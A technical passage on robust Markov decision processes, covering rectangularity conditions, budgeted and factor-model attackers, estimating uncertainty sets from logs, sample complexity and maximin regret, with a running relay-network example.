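If the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, the attacker can send the agent around it and reach the bound. Suppose instead the attacker reaches the bound in some other way, perhaps with random moves. By a theorem of Birkhoff, any table of probabilities whose rows and columns sum to 1 is a mixture of deterministic tables that give each node one successor and one predecessor. If one of these tables led back to the start early, the agent would sometimes return in fewer than $n$ steps. Each table must therefore run through all $n$ nodes, which makes it a Hamiltonian cycle.

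With four nodes and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound is about 2.91. If the edges only join the nodes in two separate pairs, the agent is back at its starting node every second step and earns about 5.26. An algorithm that could always decide whether the worst-case return equals the bound could solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem. Without the condition on incoming moves, the attacker could choose each node's successors separately, and value iteration would find the worst-case return quickly.

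Finding a good policy can be hard even when evaluating one is easy. If the attacker chooses between two kernels, evaluating a stationary policy only requires computing its return under each. Finding the policy that maximizes the smaller return is still NP-hard in general, according to Grand-Clément.

A policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best policy for the true kernel. Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) prove in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that, without rectangularity, certifying a bound on one policy's regret is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial inequality holds for all real values of its variables. In their construction, as with relays in series, a chain of uncertain steps succeeds with a probability equal to the product of the steps' success probabilities. If the attacker's choices are linked, the same variable can appear in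 many of these products, and enough such chains can represent any polynomial.

### Which sets permit dynamic programming

Grand-Clément's notes also show that, for a compact convex set, state rectangularity is necessary and sufficient for the recursion to give the correct guaranteed value under every choice of rewards, discount factor and starting distribution. For the simpler recursion, which finds a worst case for each action separately, the necessary and sufficient condition is that the set's convex hull is state-action rectangular.

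The proofs use an equivalent condition that a modeller can check on examples. A set is state rectangular if, for any payoffs assigned to the combinations of state, action and next state, a single kernel in the set minimises the sum of the actions' expected payoffs in every state at once. The two relays don't meet this condition. If every successful hop has a payoff of 1, the attacker minimises the payoff at each relay by compromising that relay, but can't compromise both.

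A similar theorem applies to compact convex sets when there are at least two states and two actions. If, for every choice of rewards and discount factor, some policy is optimal from every starting distribution, then the set must be state rectangular.

Despite these results, a credal set that fails for some rewards may still work for the rewards in a particular problem. An agent that observes more than the ordinary state may also be able to use a recursion on a larger state space.

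### Adding the remaining budget to the state

The second way suits an attacker with a limited number of attacks. Shie Mannor, Ofir Mebel and Huan Xu introduced such a model in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012). As Grand-Clément describes it, the transitions normally follow a known kernel $\hat P$. After seeing the state and the action, the attacker may replace the distribution given by $\hat P$ with another member of the credal set $K(s,a)$, but at most $k$ times along any one trajectory.

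The limit links different states, but the links disappear if the state also records how many attacks remain. Let $v(s,b)$ be the guaranteed value in state $s$ with $b$ attacks left. For $b\ge1$,

$$v(s,b)=\max_a\min\Big\{\sum_{s'}\hat P(s,a,s')\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s',b)\big),\;\min_{p\in K(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s',b-1)\big)\Big\}.$$

The first term is the value if the attacker does not attack, and the second is the value if it uses one of its attacks. When $b=0$, only the first term remains. In the enlarged model, the attacker chooses separately for each state, budget and action, so the model is state-action rectangular and value iteration works again. The number of states grows by a factor of $k+1$, and the optimal action may depend on $b$.

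For the two relays, with no discounting and $b=1$ at the start, the value at the second relay is 0.6 if the attack is still available and 0.9 if the attacker has used it. The value at the first relay is $\min\{0.9\cdot0.6,\;0.6\cdot0.9\}=0.54$, which is correct.

This recursion assumes that the agent knows $b$, whereas an agent in an ordinary robust MDP sees only states and its own actions. Suppose that an attack lowers the second relay's success probability to 0.3 rather than 0.6, and that after the first hop the sender can instead give the message to a courier who delivers with probability 0.7. If the sender can see whether the attacker attacked the first relay, it uses the second relay after an attack and the courier otherwise. The message then arrives with probability at least $\min\{0.9\cdot0.7,\;0.6\cdot0.9\}=0.54$.

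A sender that can't see the attacks must commit to using the second relay with some probability $y$. The message arrives with probability $0.6(0.7+0.2y)$ if the attacker strikes the first relay, and $0.9(0.7-0.4y)$ if it waits for the second. The best guarantee is about 0.47, at $y=0.4375$, where the two are equal. This is worse than the safe route's 0.5, so the sender would pick the wrong route if it trusted the recursion.

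The agent can rarely detect an attack from outcomes alone. The first relay loses one message in ten without any interference, so the agent can't tell from a single loss or success whether the attacker interfered. Grand-Clément notes that the agent could infer a deviation from an outcome that is impossible under the normal kernel. Otherwise, the agent needs a separate signal, such as a tamper seal on each relay.

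The count also has to match the attacker's real limit. In this model, an attacker that strikes the same relay on two visits uses two attacks, but a hijacked machine can misbehave every time a message passes through it. If the limit is on the number of hijacked machines, the enlarged state must record which machines the attacker has taken over. With at most two of twenty machines hijacked, there are already 211 possible sets.

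### k-rectangular sets

Mannor, Mebel and Xu later generalised the idea to *k-rectangular* sets, which apply to finite-horizon problems in which the process visits each state at most once. For any group of states not yet visited, the attacker's earlier choices may affect which kernels are still possible, but the set of possible kernels is always one of at most $k$ sets. A state rectangular set has $k=1$, because earlier choices have no effect on what is possible later. A budget of $K$ attacks has $k=K+1$, with one set for each number of attacks that may be left.

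The enlarged state carries a label for the set of possibilities that remains. Each state has at most $k$ labels, so the enlarged model has at most $k$ times as many states. To update the label at each step, the agent must learn the distributions that the attacker chose for all the actions in that state, not just see the next state.

Even when the agent has this information, $k$ can be very large or infinite. Suppose the attacker has $l$ separate plans and each plan is a rectangular set. After some steps, any nonempty subset of the plans may still be consistent with what the attacker has done, so there can be up to $2^l-1$ labels, or more than a million for 20 plans. If the attacker could divide a total reduction of 0.3 between the relays in any proportion, the remaining budget could take infinitely many values, and no finite $k$ would be enough. A modeller can round the remaining budget up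 to the next of a few fixed levels. This gives the attacker slightly more power than it really has, so the guarantee stays valid. Grand-Clément adds that it is unclear how to extend $k$-rectangularity to infinite horizons, where the process may return to the same states.

### Factor models

In a factor model, a few shared distributions determine all the transitions:

$$P(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}u_i(s,a)\,w_i.$$

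The weights $u_i(s,a)$ are known, nonnegative and sum to 1 for each state and action. The attacker chooses the factors $w_1,\dots,w_m$, each a distribution over next states. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clément, 2018) motivates the model with an example from healthcare. A patient's genetics may affect the course of a disease at every stage, so an error in one transition probability tends to come with errors in others.

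If the attacker could link the factors arbitrarily, the model could represent every uncertainty set, including the intractable ones. Goyal and Grand-Clément therefore require the attacker to choose each factor $w_i$ from a separate set, independently of the others. They show that, under this condition, some optimal policy is stationary and deterministic, and that value iteration finds it.

Suppose that one relay passes 20% of its messages through a hijacked exchange, and another relay passes 40% through the same one. The attacker can't tell which relay a message came from, so the exchange delivers, returns or loses all messages with the same probabilities $w$. This links the attacker's choices in two states. But if the rewards don't depend on the next state, the attacker does best by sending every message to whichever next state has the lowest value, and that state is the same for both relays,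 so the link doesn't weaken the attack.

The same argument works in general. The attacker controls the part $\sum_i u_i(s,a)\min_{w_i}\sum_{s'}w_i(s')v(s')$ of the recursion, and the inner minimum doesn't depend on $s$ or $a$, so the same choice of factors is worst for every state and action. We can also add a state for each factor, so that the process first moves to factor $i$ with probability $u_i(s,a)$ and the attacker chooses $w_i$ there. The enlarged model is state-action rectangular.

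The condition on rewards is essential. Suppose the sender pays one fine when a message from the first relay gets lost and another when a message from the second comes back. The exchange would then benefit from treating messages from the two relays differently, but it can't. The coin-betting game is a factor model with a single factor, and memory helps there because the rewards depend on the next toss.

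Evaluation becomes NP-hard too, even with one factor. In a proof that Grand-Clément credits ChatGPT with finding, the attacker chooses one distribution over the nodes of a graph, and every next state is drawn from it. The agent earns 0 if an edge joins two successive nodes and 1 otherwise. The attacker does best by spreading the probability evenly over the largest group of nodes that all have edges to one another. With $\omega$ nodes in the group, the agent earns an average of $1/\omega$ per step, because it earns 1 only when a node repeats. Computing the worst-case return therefore gives the size of the largest such group, which is NP-hard to find.

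Transition distributions with a common cause don't always fit a factor model. Suppose two relays in series run the same faulty software and succeed with the same unknown probability. Success at the first relay leads to the second, and success at the second leads to delivery. The relays therefore have different distributions over next states and need two factors. The tractable model requires that the attacker can choose factors independently, which is impossible here because both depend on the same probability.

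In experiments, Goyal and Grand-Clément found that factor models gave less conservative policies than state rectangular sets. According to Grand-Clément's later notes, when rewards don't depend on the next state, a factor model gives every stationary policy the same worst-case return as the smallest state-action rectangular set containing the model's set. The improvement must then come from narrower sets within each state rather than from links between states. Li and Shapiro also show how to rewrite any problem with a factor set as one with a state rectangular set. They define a broader class that contains both kinds of set and still allows the recursion.

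### Replacing the set with a rectangular one

If no exception applies, the modeller can replace the uncertainty set with its rectangular extension, the smallest rectangular set that contains it. To build the state-rectangular version, the modeller collects for each state every list of distributions, one per action, that some permitted kernel assigns to it, then lets the attacker combine these lists freely across states. The state-action version does the same with single distributions for each state-action pair.

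Using a larger set than necessary keeps the guarantee valid but can make it very loose. With five relays in series and one attack, the true worst case is $0.6\cdot0.9^4\approx0.39$, while the extension gives $0.6^5\approx0.08$. Each further relay multiplies the ratio between the two values by 1.5.

For a compact state-action rectangular extension, value iteration also yields the attacker's worst choice for every state and action. If these choices together form a kernel in the original set, the guaranteed value is exact and the policy is also optimal for the original problem. In the relay example, these choices involve compromising both relays, which the attacker can't do, so the guaranteed value of 0.36 may be too low.

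The modeller can then evaluate candidate policies against the true limit. This is easy for an attacker with $k$ attacks, even if the agent can't see the attacks. The policy is fixed and doesn't depend on the remaining budget, which the attacker always knows, so the recursion with $v(s,b)$ applies with the policy's action probabilities in place of the maximum. It's also worth evaluating some policies that the extension ranked lower. The extension ranks the safe route first, at 0.5 to the relays' 0.36, but the relays deliver with probability 0.54 against the real attacker.

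## Estimating the fixed part of the transitions from data

Suppose the sender logs 1,000 messages sent through the relay while the attacker's machines deliver everything they handle. The log will contain about 900 deliveries and 100 retries. A sender that treats these frequencies as the true transition probabilities will value the relay at $0.9/0.91\approx0.989$, although the relay's guaranteed value is only 0.732. A longer log of the same behavior would make the sender more confident in this overestimate.

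### What a log can't show

Let $b(s')$ be the fixed mass on successor $s'$, and let $\bar p(s')$ be the frequency of $s'$ in a very long log. The attacker can only add to the fixed mass, so $b(s')\le\bar p(s')$. The log therefore gives upper bounds on the fixed masses, but a guarantee requires lower bounds. The log above is consistent with both a relay that has no attacker, where $b=(0.9,0.1,0)$, and a relay that the attacker controls completely, where $b=(0,0,0)$.

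The upper bounds tighten when the attacker behaves badly. If the attacker delays everything for a week, that week's frequencies are $(0.6,0.4,0)$, and the two logs together imply that $b$ is at most $(0.6,0.1,0)$. These are the true fixed masses, but the sender cannot know this, because the attacker may be able to do worse than it has so far.

The sender can do better if it knows the attacker's share $\epsilon$ of the traffic. The attacker can't have contributed more than $\epsilon$ to any successor, so

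$$\max\{0,\;\bar p(s')-\epsilon\}\;\le\; b(s')\;\le\;\bar p(s').$$

This holds even if the attacker changes its behaviour during the log, because $\bar p$ is an average over the whole log. With $\epsilon=0.3$ and the well-behaved log, the honest machines must deliver at least 0.6 of all messages. Combining this bound with the cap of 0.2 on what the attacker can lose gives the correct guarantee of 0.732.

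But the attacker can spoil this estimate. If it loses 0.2 of the messages and delivers its other 0.1, the logged frequencies are $(0.7,0.1,0.2)$. Unless the sender knows that honest machines never lose messages, it must allow that they caused all the losses and the attacker delivered its full 0.3. The fixed part could then be $(0.4,0.1,0.2)$, and the guarantee drops to $0.4/0.82\approx0.488$. This lower bound is valid, but it would lead the sender to give up a relay that is better than sending directly.

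Outcomes alone therefore can't separate the fixed part from the open part. The sender can get the missing information in three ways:

- **Knowledge of the system.** The sender may know that a router assigns messages to the ten machines at random, or that one machine keeps backups that nobody can delete.
- **Attack-free runs.** The sender can test the honest machines in isolation, or use records from before the hijack if these show which machine handled each message. The machines must behave the same way in the test as they do under attack. If hijacked machines can flood the honest ones with traffic, for example, a test on a quiet network will overstate the fixed part.
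- **Marked logs.** Each honest machine can sign the messages it handles. The attacker must be unable to forge these signatures, since otherwise it could pass off its own deliveries as honest ones.

### From marked runs to a guaranteed value

With marked runs, the estimate takes four steps:

1. For each state and action, count the runs in which the honest part led to each successor, and divide by the number of all runs, including those the attacker handled.
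2. Subtract a margin for sampling error to get a lower bound on each fixed mass.
3. Leave all the remaining mass open to the attacker, subject to any caps that are known to hold.
4. Solve the resulting robust MDP.

The third step gives the attacker its own share and also the mass that the sender is unsure about. This is deliberately pessimistic.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple margin. For $N$ independent runs, the probability that an observed frequency exceeds the true probability by more than $h$ is at most $e^{-2Nh^2}$. If the sender needs $m$ lower bounds to hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$, it can allow each one a failure probability of $\delta/m$, because the chance that any of them fails is at most the sum of their individual chances. This argument is called a union bound. The margin is then

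$$h=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

Suppose that in 1,000 marked runs through the relay, honest machines delivered 600 messages and returned 100, and hijacked machines handled the other 300. With two lower bounds and $\delta=0.05$, the margin is $\sqrt{\ln(40)/2000}\approx0.043$. The lower bound on honest deliveries falls from 0.6 to 0.557, and the one on honest retries from 0.1 to 0.057. The cap of 0.2 on losses stays in place, because it follows from the random routing and from the fact that honest machines never lose messages. The worst distribution is now $(0.557,0.243,0.2)$, and the guaranteed value is

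$$\frac{0.557}{1-0.9\cdot0.243}\approx0.713.$$

This is still more than the 0.685 from direct sending. If the lower bound on deliveries fell to 0.5, the worst distribution would be $(0.5,0.3,0.2)$, the same as for direct sending. The relay is therefore the better choice whenever the margin is below 0.1, and 185 runs with the same observed frequencies are enough to bring the margin below that level. With 10,000 runs, the guarantee rises to about 0.726. More data cannot raise it above 0.732, because the attacker still controls 0.3 of the probability.

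The cap needs the same care as the lower bounds. Suppose the sender has seen no honest machine lose a message in 1,000 runs, but doesn't know that they never do. Hoeffding's inequality then allows for an honest-loss probability of up to 0.043. The worst distribution becomes $(0.557,0.2,0.243)$ and the relay is worth only 0.679, so the sender would choose direct sending. An exact binomial calculation gives a much tighter bound of 0.0037, because with any higher probability of honest loss, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 runs would be less than 0.025. With this bound, the relay is worth 0.710 and remains the better choice.

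### Why the computed value holds

Let $\mathcal P^*$ be the set of kernels that the attacker can actually produce. If there is no attacker, it contains only the true kernel. Let $\hat{\mathcal P}$ be the set estimated from data, let $\hat\pi$ be the policy computed from it, and let

$$\hat v=\min_{P\in\hat{\mathcal P}}R(\hat\pi,P)$$

be that policy's computed value. Suppose that $\hat{\mathcal P}$ contains $\mathcal P^*$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Whenever it does, every kernel $P$ in $\mathcal P^*$ is one of those over which the minimum was taken, so $R(\hat\pi,P)\ge\hat v$. The policy therefore earns at least its computed value, whatever the attacker does, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

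The sender may use the same data to estimate the set and to choose the policy. This is often a statistical error, but it is valid here because the inequality holds for all policies at once whenever the set is large enough. The policy doesn't need to be optimal, as long as $\hat v$ is not above the policy's true minimum value over $\hat{\mathcal P}$. In practice, this means subtracting the remaining error of value iteration from the computed value.

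For credal sets with fixed masses and caps, $\hat{\mathcal P}$ contains $\mathcal P^*$ if every estimated lower bound is at most the true fixed mass and every estimated cap is at least the true cap. Because these sets are state-action rectangular, the guarantee also covers an adaptive attacker.

The 95% applies to the whole procedure of collecting data and computing a policy. If many senders followed it, at least 95% of them would get a policy whose expected return is at least the value they computed. The share could be higher, because a policy can earn its computed value even if the set is too small.

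The union bound makes the method practical for large models, because the margin depends on $m$ only through its logarithm. With 1,000 runs for each state and action, the margin only about doubles, from 0.039 for a single lower bound to 0.078 for 10,000. The failure probability must be divided, not the margin. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Simão and colleagues, 2022) prints a formula that divides the margin by the number of transitions. Taken literally, this makes the intervals narrower as the model grows, when they need to become wider.

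### Nested sets at several confidence levels

With a single 95% set, the agent treats all parameter values inside the set alike and ignores those outside. Xu and Mannor (2010) instead use a sequence of nested sets, each with its own confidence level, in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Their agent considers every probability distribution over the unknown parameters that is consistent with all of these levels, and maximises its expected reward under the worst one. They show that this problem reduces to a standard robust MDP with a single uncertainty set.

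The reduction works because only the average kernel matters. Grand-Clément proves this for models in which the transition probabilities are drawn afresh at every step and the agent never observes them. Consider the fixed mass on delivery in the relay example. After 1,000 marked runs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of about 0.58 at the 50% level and 0.56 at the 95% level. The only bound that is certain is 0. The worst distribution that agrees with these levels puts probability 0.5 on 0.58, 0.45 on 0.56 and 0.05 on 0, for an average of

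$$0.5\cdot0.58+0.45\cdot0.56+0.05\cdot0=0.542.$$

Solving the relay problem with this one number gives the sender a value of 0.706. This value is an average that includes the 5% of cases that a single 95% set does not cover.

There are two reasons to be careful with this figure. A confidence level describes how often a procedure succeeds, and the calculation treats it as a probability that the parameter lies in the set. This requires either a prior or a willingness to read the levels that way. The assumption of fresh draws also matters. The honest machines have one true delivery rate, which stays the same from message to message. If the rate is drawn once from the same distribution and then kept, a sender that always uses the relay expects only

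$$0.5\cdot0.723+0.45\cdot0.714+0.05\cdot0\approx0.683,$$

which is slightly less than it would get by sending directly. Fresh draws make the relay look better because a sender that gets a retry may have a better rate the next time. Grand-Clément notes that the problem with a single draw is intractable in general, even when there are only two possible kernels.

Nested sets are meant for the fixed part of the transitions. The attacker's share should stay unrestricted at every level, because the attacker can choose the option that the sender thought least likely.

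### Learning an interval MDP while sampling continues

So far, the sender has chosen the number of runs in advance. Many algorithms instead sample the system, turn the counts into an interval MDP, solve it for a lower and an upper bound on the optimal value, and repeat until the two bounds are close enough.

Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, identify a flaw in the justification for most of these algorithms. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid at a sample size fixed beforehand, but an algorithm that checks repeatedly and stops when the result looks precise enough has many chances to be wrong. They prove that, for some transition probabilities, a standard interval such as Hoeffding's, updated after every sample, will with probability 1 exclude the true value at some point, provided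 the error rate is small enough. They conclude that several published correctness proofs are invalid, including that of Suilen, Simão and colleagues. They found no case in which the existing programs reliably fail, and they attribute this to Hoeffding's inequality being conservative.

One remedy is to divide the failure probability among the checks. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger did this in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019), with shares that shrink exponentially from one check to the next. If the checks are evenly spaced, however, these shares shrink too fast for the margin to go to zero. For example, a sender that checks after every 100 runs and halves the share each time will never get a margin below about 0.059. If the share for the $i$-th check is proportional to $1/i^2$, the margin does go to zero.

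Confidence sequences are more efficient. They give an interval after every sample, and with high probability all of these intervals are correct at once. To test a candidate value $q$ for a transition probability, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money. Before each run, the gambler uses the earlier runs to decide how to bet on the outcome, at odds that would be fair if $q$ were correct. If $q$ is correct, the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1, and by Ville's inequality the probability that the wealth ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. The method rejects $q$ once the wealth reaches $1/\delta$, and the values not yet rejected form the interval. In the experiments by Kueffner and colleagues, their program needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous state of the art.

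All of these methods assume that each use of an action draws its successor independently from the same distribution. An honest machine may satisfy this assumption, but an attacker doesn't have to. If the sender applied Hoeffding intervals to the unmarked log of 1,000 messages, it would compute a "guaranteed" value of about 0.935 for the relay. That would be a valid 95% bound if the attacker had committed to its behaviour before the log began. But an adaptive attacker can start losing messages after the log ends, and the sender can't tell from the log which kind of attacker produced it.

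The algorithms also require information about which successors are possible. Some take the list of successors as given. Others assume that every possible transition has probability at least $p_{\min}$, a known constant, so that once the lower bounds on the observed successors' probabilities add up to $1-p_{\min}$ or more, no others can exist. Kueffner and colleagues explain that without either assumption, no finite sample can guarantee anything about the probability of eventually reaching a goal, since one unseen transition could change it from 0 to 1. An attacker violates the second assumption if it can keep an outcome such as "lost" at probability zero until the sender has finished sampling.

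### Learning robust values without estimating the transitions

An agent can also learn robust values directly from observed transitions, without estimating a kernel. Yue Wang and Shaofeng Zou gave an early algorithm for contamination sets in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021). It adapts Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the value of each action in each state and adjusts it after every step. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and reaches $s'$, the robust version makes the update

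$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\Big((1-\epsilon)V(s')+\epsilon\min_{x}V(x)\Big)\Big],$$

where $V(x)=\max_{a'}Q(x,a')$ and $\alpha$ is a small step size. The observed successor stands in for the known part of the transition. The attacker's part needs no data, because its worst choice is the state with the lowest current estimate. Wang and Zou proved that the estimates converge to the robust values, and that they do so as fast as in ordinary Q-learning up to a constant factor.

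The agent must know $\epsilon$ in advance and train only on transitions from the uncontaminated distribution. Training on the full log from the well-behaved attacker would give the uncapped relay a value of 0.672 instead of the correct 0.659.

### How many simulator runs are enough

Most theoretical results on sample size assume a simulator that can sample a next state for any state and action. The learner draws $N$ independent samples for each of the $SA$ pairs from a nominal kernel, estimates that kernel, puts a ball of known radius $\rho$ around each estimated distribution, and solves the resulting robust MDP. The results concern the total number of samples the learner needs to find a policy whose worst-case value is within $\eta$ of the best possible.

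*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) proves new bounds for one type of ball and collects the best known results for others. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, and $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive probability in the nominal kernel.

| Uncertainty set | Samples, as a multiple of $SA/\eta^2$ | Status |
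|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary MDP) | $\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3}$ | optimal |
| Total variation or $L_p$ ball | $\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\min\{\frac1\rho,\frac1{1-\gamma}\}$ | optimal |
| $\chi^2$ ball | $\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3}\big(1+\frac{\max\{\rho,\sqrt\rho\}}{1-\gamma}\big)$ | optimal for some radii |
| KL ball, $\rho<1$ | $\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3}\big(1+\min\{e^{\rho/p_{\min}},\frac{\sqrt\rho}{p_{\min}}\}+\frac{\sqrt\rho}{1-\gamma}\big)$ | optimal for some radii |
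| Contamination | $\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^5}$ | upper bound only |

The total variation distance is half the $L_1$ distance. The $\chi^2$ and KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergences instead measure changes relative to the nominal probabilities, so the same absolute change adds more to the divergence if it affects a rare successor state.

Planning for an attacker can require fewer samples than planning without one. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a total variation radius of 0.2, the formula gives a twentieth as many samples as for an ordinary MDP. The attacker limits how much the values of states can differ, and sampling errors matter less when those values are similar. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the attacker can move probability $\rho$ to the worst state at every step, the gap $D$ between the values of the best and worst states satisfies $D\le1+\gamma(1-\rho)D$, so $D$ is at most $1/\rho$. Without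 an attacker, the gap can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$.

With a KL ball, the attacker can change the probabilities of successors that occur under the nominal kernel, but it can't add new ones. Once $\rho$ reaches $\ln(1/p_{\min})$, the attacker can put all the probability on any one of these successors, so the learner only needs to find out which successors are possible. This takes about $SA/p_{\min}$ samples, whatever the desired accuracy.

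*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports that the total variation bound is tight, and lists tight bounds for broad families of other sets as an open question. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives optimal bounds for long-run average reward, again for total variation balls and with a simulator, and leaves learning without a simulator to future work.

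### Why these bounds don't cover data from an attacked system

The bounds apply to an agent that trains in a clean simulator and meets the attacker only after deployment. If the attacker is already active during data collection, the samples do not come from the nominal kernel, and the learner puts its ball around the wrong centre. In the relay example, if the attacker behaves well during data collection, the learner's centre is $(0.9,0.1,0)$. With a total variation radius of 0.2, the learner then computes a worst-case value of 0.769, above the true 0.732, and more samples will not correct the error. Every distribution in a KL ball around that centre assigns probability zero to losing a message, however large the radius.

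An attacker can also influence which states appear in the data. A simulator produces samples for every state and action, but a log only covers the states the system visited. If the sender has a backup procedure for outages and the attacker causes none during logging, the log will contain no data on how well the procedure works.

A learner can allow for a shifted centre by doubling the radius, provided the distance obeys the triangle inequality, as total variation does. If every distribution the attacker produced was within $\rho$ of the nominal one, their average was too. A ball of radius $2\rho$ around that average therefore contains the ball of radius $\rho$ around the nominal distribution. The learner only has to add a margin for sampling error.

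This protection greatly lowers the value the sender can guarantee. The $L_1$ ball of radius 0.35 around $(0.75,0.225,0.025)$ covers every attack on the relay. If the sender doesn't know this centre and has only the log from the well-behaved attacker, it needs a radius of 0.7 around $(0.9,0.1,0)$. The relay's guaranteed value is then 0.604 even with unlimited data, so the sender would send directly. With 1,000 marked runs, the sender could guarantee 0.713.

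## Learning under attack, measured against the guaranteed value

A sender with only unmarked logs can't prove in advance that the relay is worth 0.732. But if it has many messages to send, it can learn by trying the relay, and switch to direct sending if the relay does badly. While the attacker behaves well, the sender earns more than 0.732 per message. If the attacker turns hostile, the sender can see the damage and respond, so the important quantity is how much it loses before it adapts.

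### Maximin regret

Suppose the agent plays $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each. It picks a policy before each episode and afterwards sees the trajectory of states, actions and rewards. It knows a class of models, where each model $M$ assigns to every policy $\pi$ a credal set $M(\pi)$ of distributions over trajectories. In a robust MDP, $M(\pi)$ contains every distribution the attacker can produce by picking, at each step, a member of the credal set for the current state and action.

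In every episode, the attacker picks a distribution over trajectories. It may react to everything that has happened so far and to the agent's current policy, and the agent never sees the distribution, only the one trajectory drawn from it. A model is true if the attacker's choices always stay inside its credal sets. If $V_M$ is the guaranteed value of one episode under model $M$, the maximin regret is how far the agent falls short of it in total:

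$$K\,V_M-\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{reward of episode }k\Big].$$

If the regret is at most $10\sqrt K$, for example, the average shortfall per episode is at most 0.1 after 10,000 episodes and 0.01 after a million.

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) motivate this problem with a robot that works among people. Fixed probabilities are a fairly good model of the robot's own movements and the objects it handles. For the people, it has only a set of possible behaviours, which may depend on how the robot has treated them before. Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the guaranteed value because competing with the usual alternative, the best policy in hindsight, can require a number of episodes exponential in $H$.

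An agent can have low maximin regret without learning what the attacker could do. If the relay's attacker can drop messages but never does, the sender never learns that it can, and not knowing does no harm as long as the attacker holds back.

### What the agent gains from a mild attacker

Suppose each message is one episode, its discounted value is the reward, and the class contains two models of the relay. In the wide model, the attacker can lose up to 20% of the messages, and the guaranteed value is 0.732. In the narrow model, the attacker can only delay messages, and the guaranteed value is 0.938. If the attacker never loses a message, both models are true. A regret bound that covers every model in the class then applies to the narrow model, so the sender's average reward must approach 0.938, even without the sender being told that the attacker only delays messages.

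The sender gets this benefit only if the class contains the narrow model and the narrow model holds for the whole run. Suppose the attacker only delays messages for the first 5,000 episodes and then starts losing them as well. The narrow model then no longer holds, and the remaining guarantee is an average of 0.732 per message over all 10,000 episodes, or 7,320 in total. The sender has already earned at least about 4,690 of that, so the bound allows its average to fall to about 0.53 in the second half, and lower still after subtracting the permitted regret. Direct sending would have secured 0.685. Protecting the learner in every stretch of time requires a bound for every stretch, which is a stronger requirement than low total regret.

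### Stochastic parts and hostile parts

In *Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Lim, Xu and Mannor (2013) studied an early version of the problem, in which transitions can be arbitrary in some parts of the state space and are purely stochastic in the others, and the agent does not know which parts are which. Appel and Kosoy classify this as a narrow special case of their own framework, where each credal set is either a single distribution or equal to a set the agent already knows.

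Lim and his colleagues give an algorithm that adapts to hostile behaviour, and they prove regret bounds similar to those for a purely stochastic MDP. The relay example shows why it is plausible that a possible attacker adds so little regret. A sender that knows the relay's credal set, but not whether anyone has hijacked the relay, can start by assuming that the relay is stochastic, estimate its delivery rate, and keep checking whether new results fit the old ones. If the relay delivers 900 of the first 1,000 messages and then only 60 of the next 100, then by Hoeffding's inequality the probability of such a drop under a fixed delivery rate is below one in ten million. The sender can then reclassify the relay as hostile and plan with the known credal set.

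To pass such checks, an attacker has to keep behaving almost like a fixed distribution, and then the sender's estimates are almost right. The agent never has to reverse a reclassification, so at most $SA$ can occur, one for each state-action pair.

This depends heavily on knowing the hostile set in advance. In the journal version of their paper, Lim and colleagues call choosing an appropriate uncertainty set a crucial issue that the literature had largely not addressed.

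### Learning the values without a model

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) dropped the assumption of a known set in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*. Their agent plays an unknown stochastic game without seeing its opponent's actions. They proved that its regret against the guaranteed value grows no faster than $K^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, which to their knowledge was the first sublinear bound for this setting. Appel and Kosoy give the full bound as $H^2(SAK^2)^{1/3}$.

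The algorithm is a variant of V-learning. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, describe a closely related version. For each state and step, the agent keeps a value estimate and a separate bandit algorithm, which is a rule for choosing among actions based on their past payoffs. The rule must cope with payoffs that an opponent controls. At every visit to a state, the agent

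1. draws an action from that state's bandit algorithm;
2. observes the reward and the next state;
3. reports the reward plus the next state's estimated value to the bandit algorithm as the payoff;
4. from time to time, resets the state's own estimate to the average payoff plus a margin for sampling error.

The agent never estimates a transition probability, so it doesn't matter how many actions the attacker has.

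This method's weakness is that its value estimates can lag behind the attacker. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by the same group, explains this with a two-step example. Suppose the agent passes through the same second-step state in every one of $K$ = 1,000,000 episodes. The attacker causes no loss there for the first 990,000 episodes and a loss of 1 in each of the last 10,000. At the end, the running average of the loss is still only 0.01. Over those last 10,000 episodes, the first step receives reports totalling about 50 units of loss, while the agent actually loses 10,000, which is $K^{2/3}$.

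Forgetting old data faster reduces the lag but makes the estimates noisier. If the agent effectively remembers the last $W$ visits, slow adaptation causes a loss of about $W$ and repeated relearning causes a loss of about $K/\sqrt W$. The two are equal at $W=K^{2/3}$, so the total loss is again of order $K^{2/3}$. For one version of V-learning with a fixed forgetting rate, Liu and colleagues prove that no choice of the rate achieves a lower order.

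### A one-sided distance between credal sets

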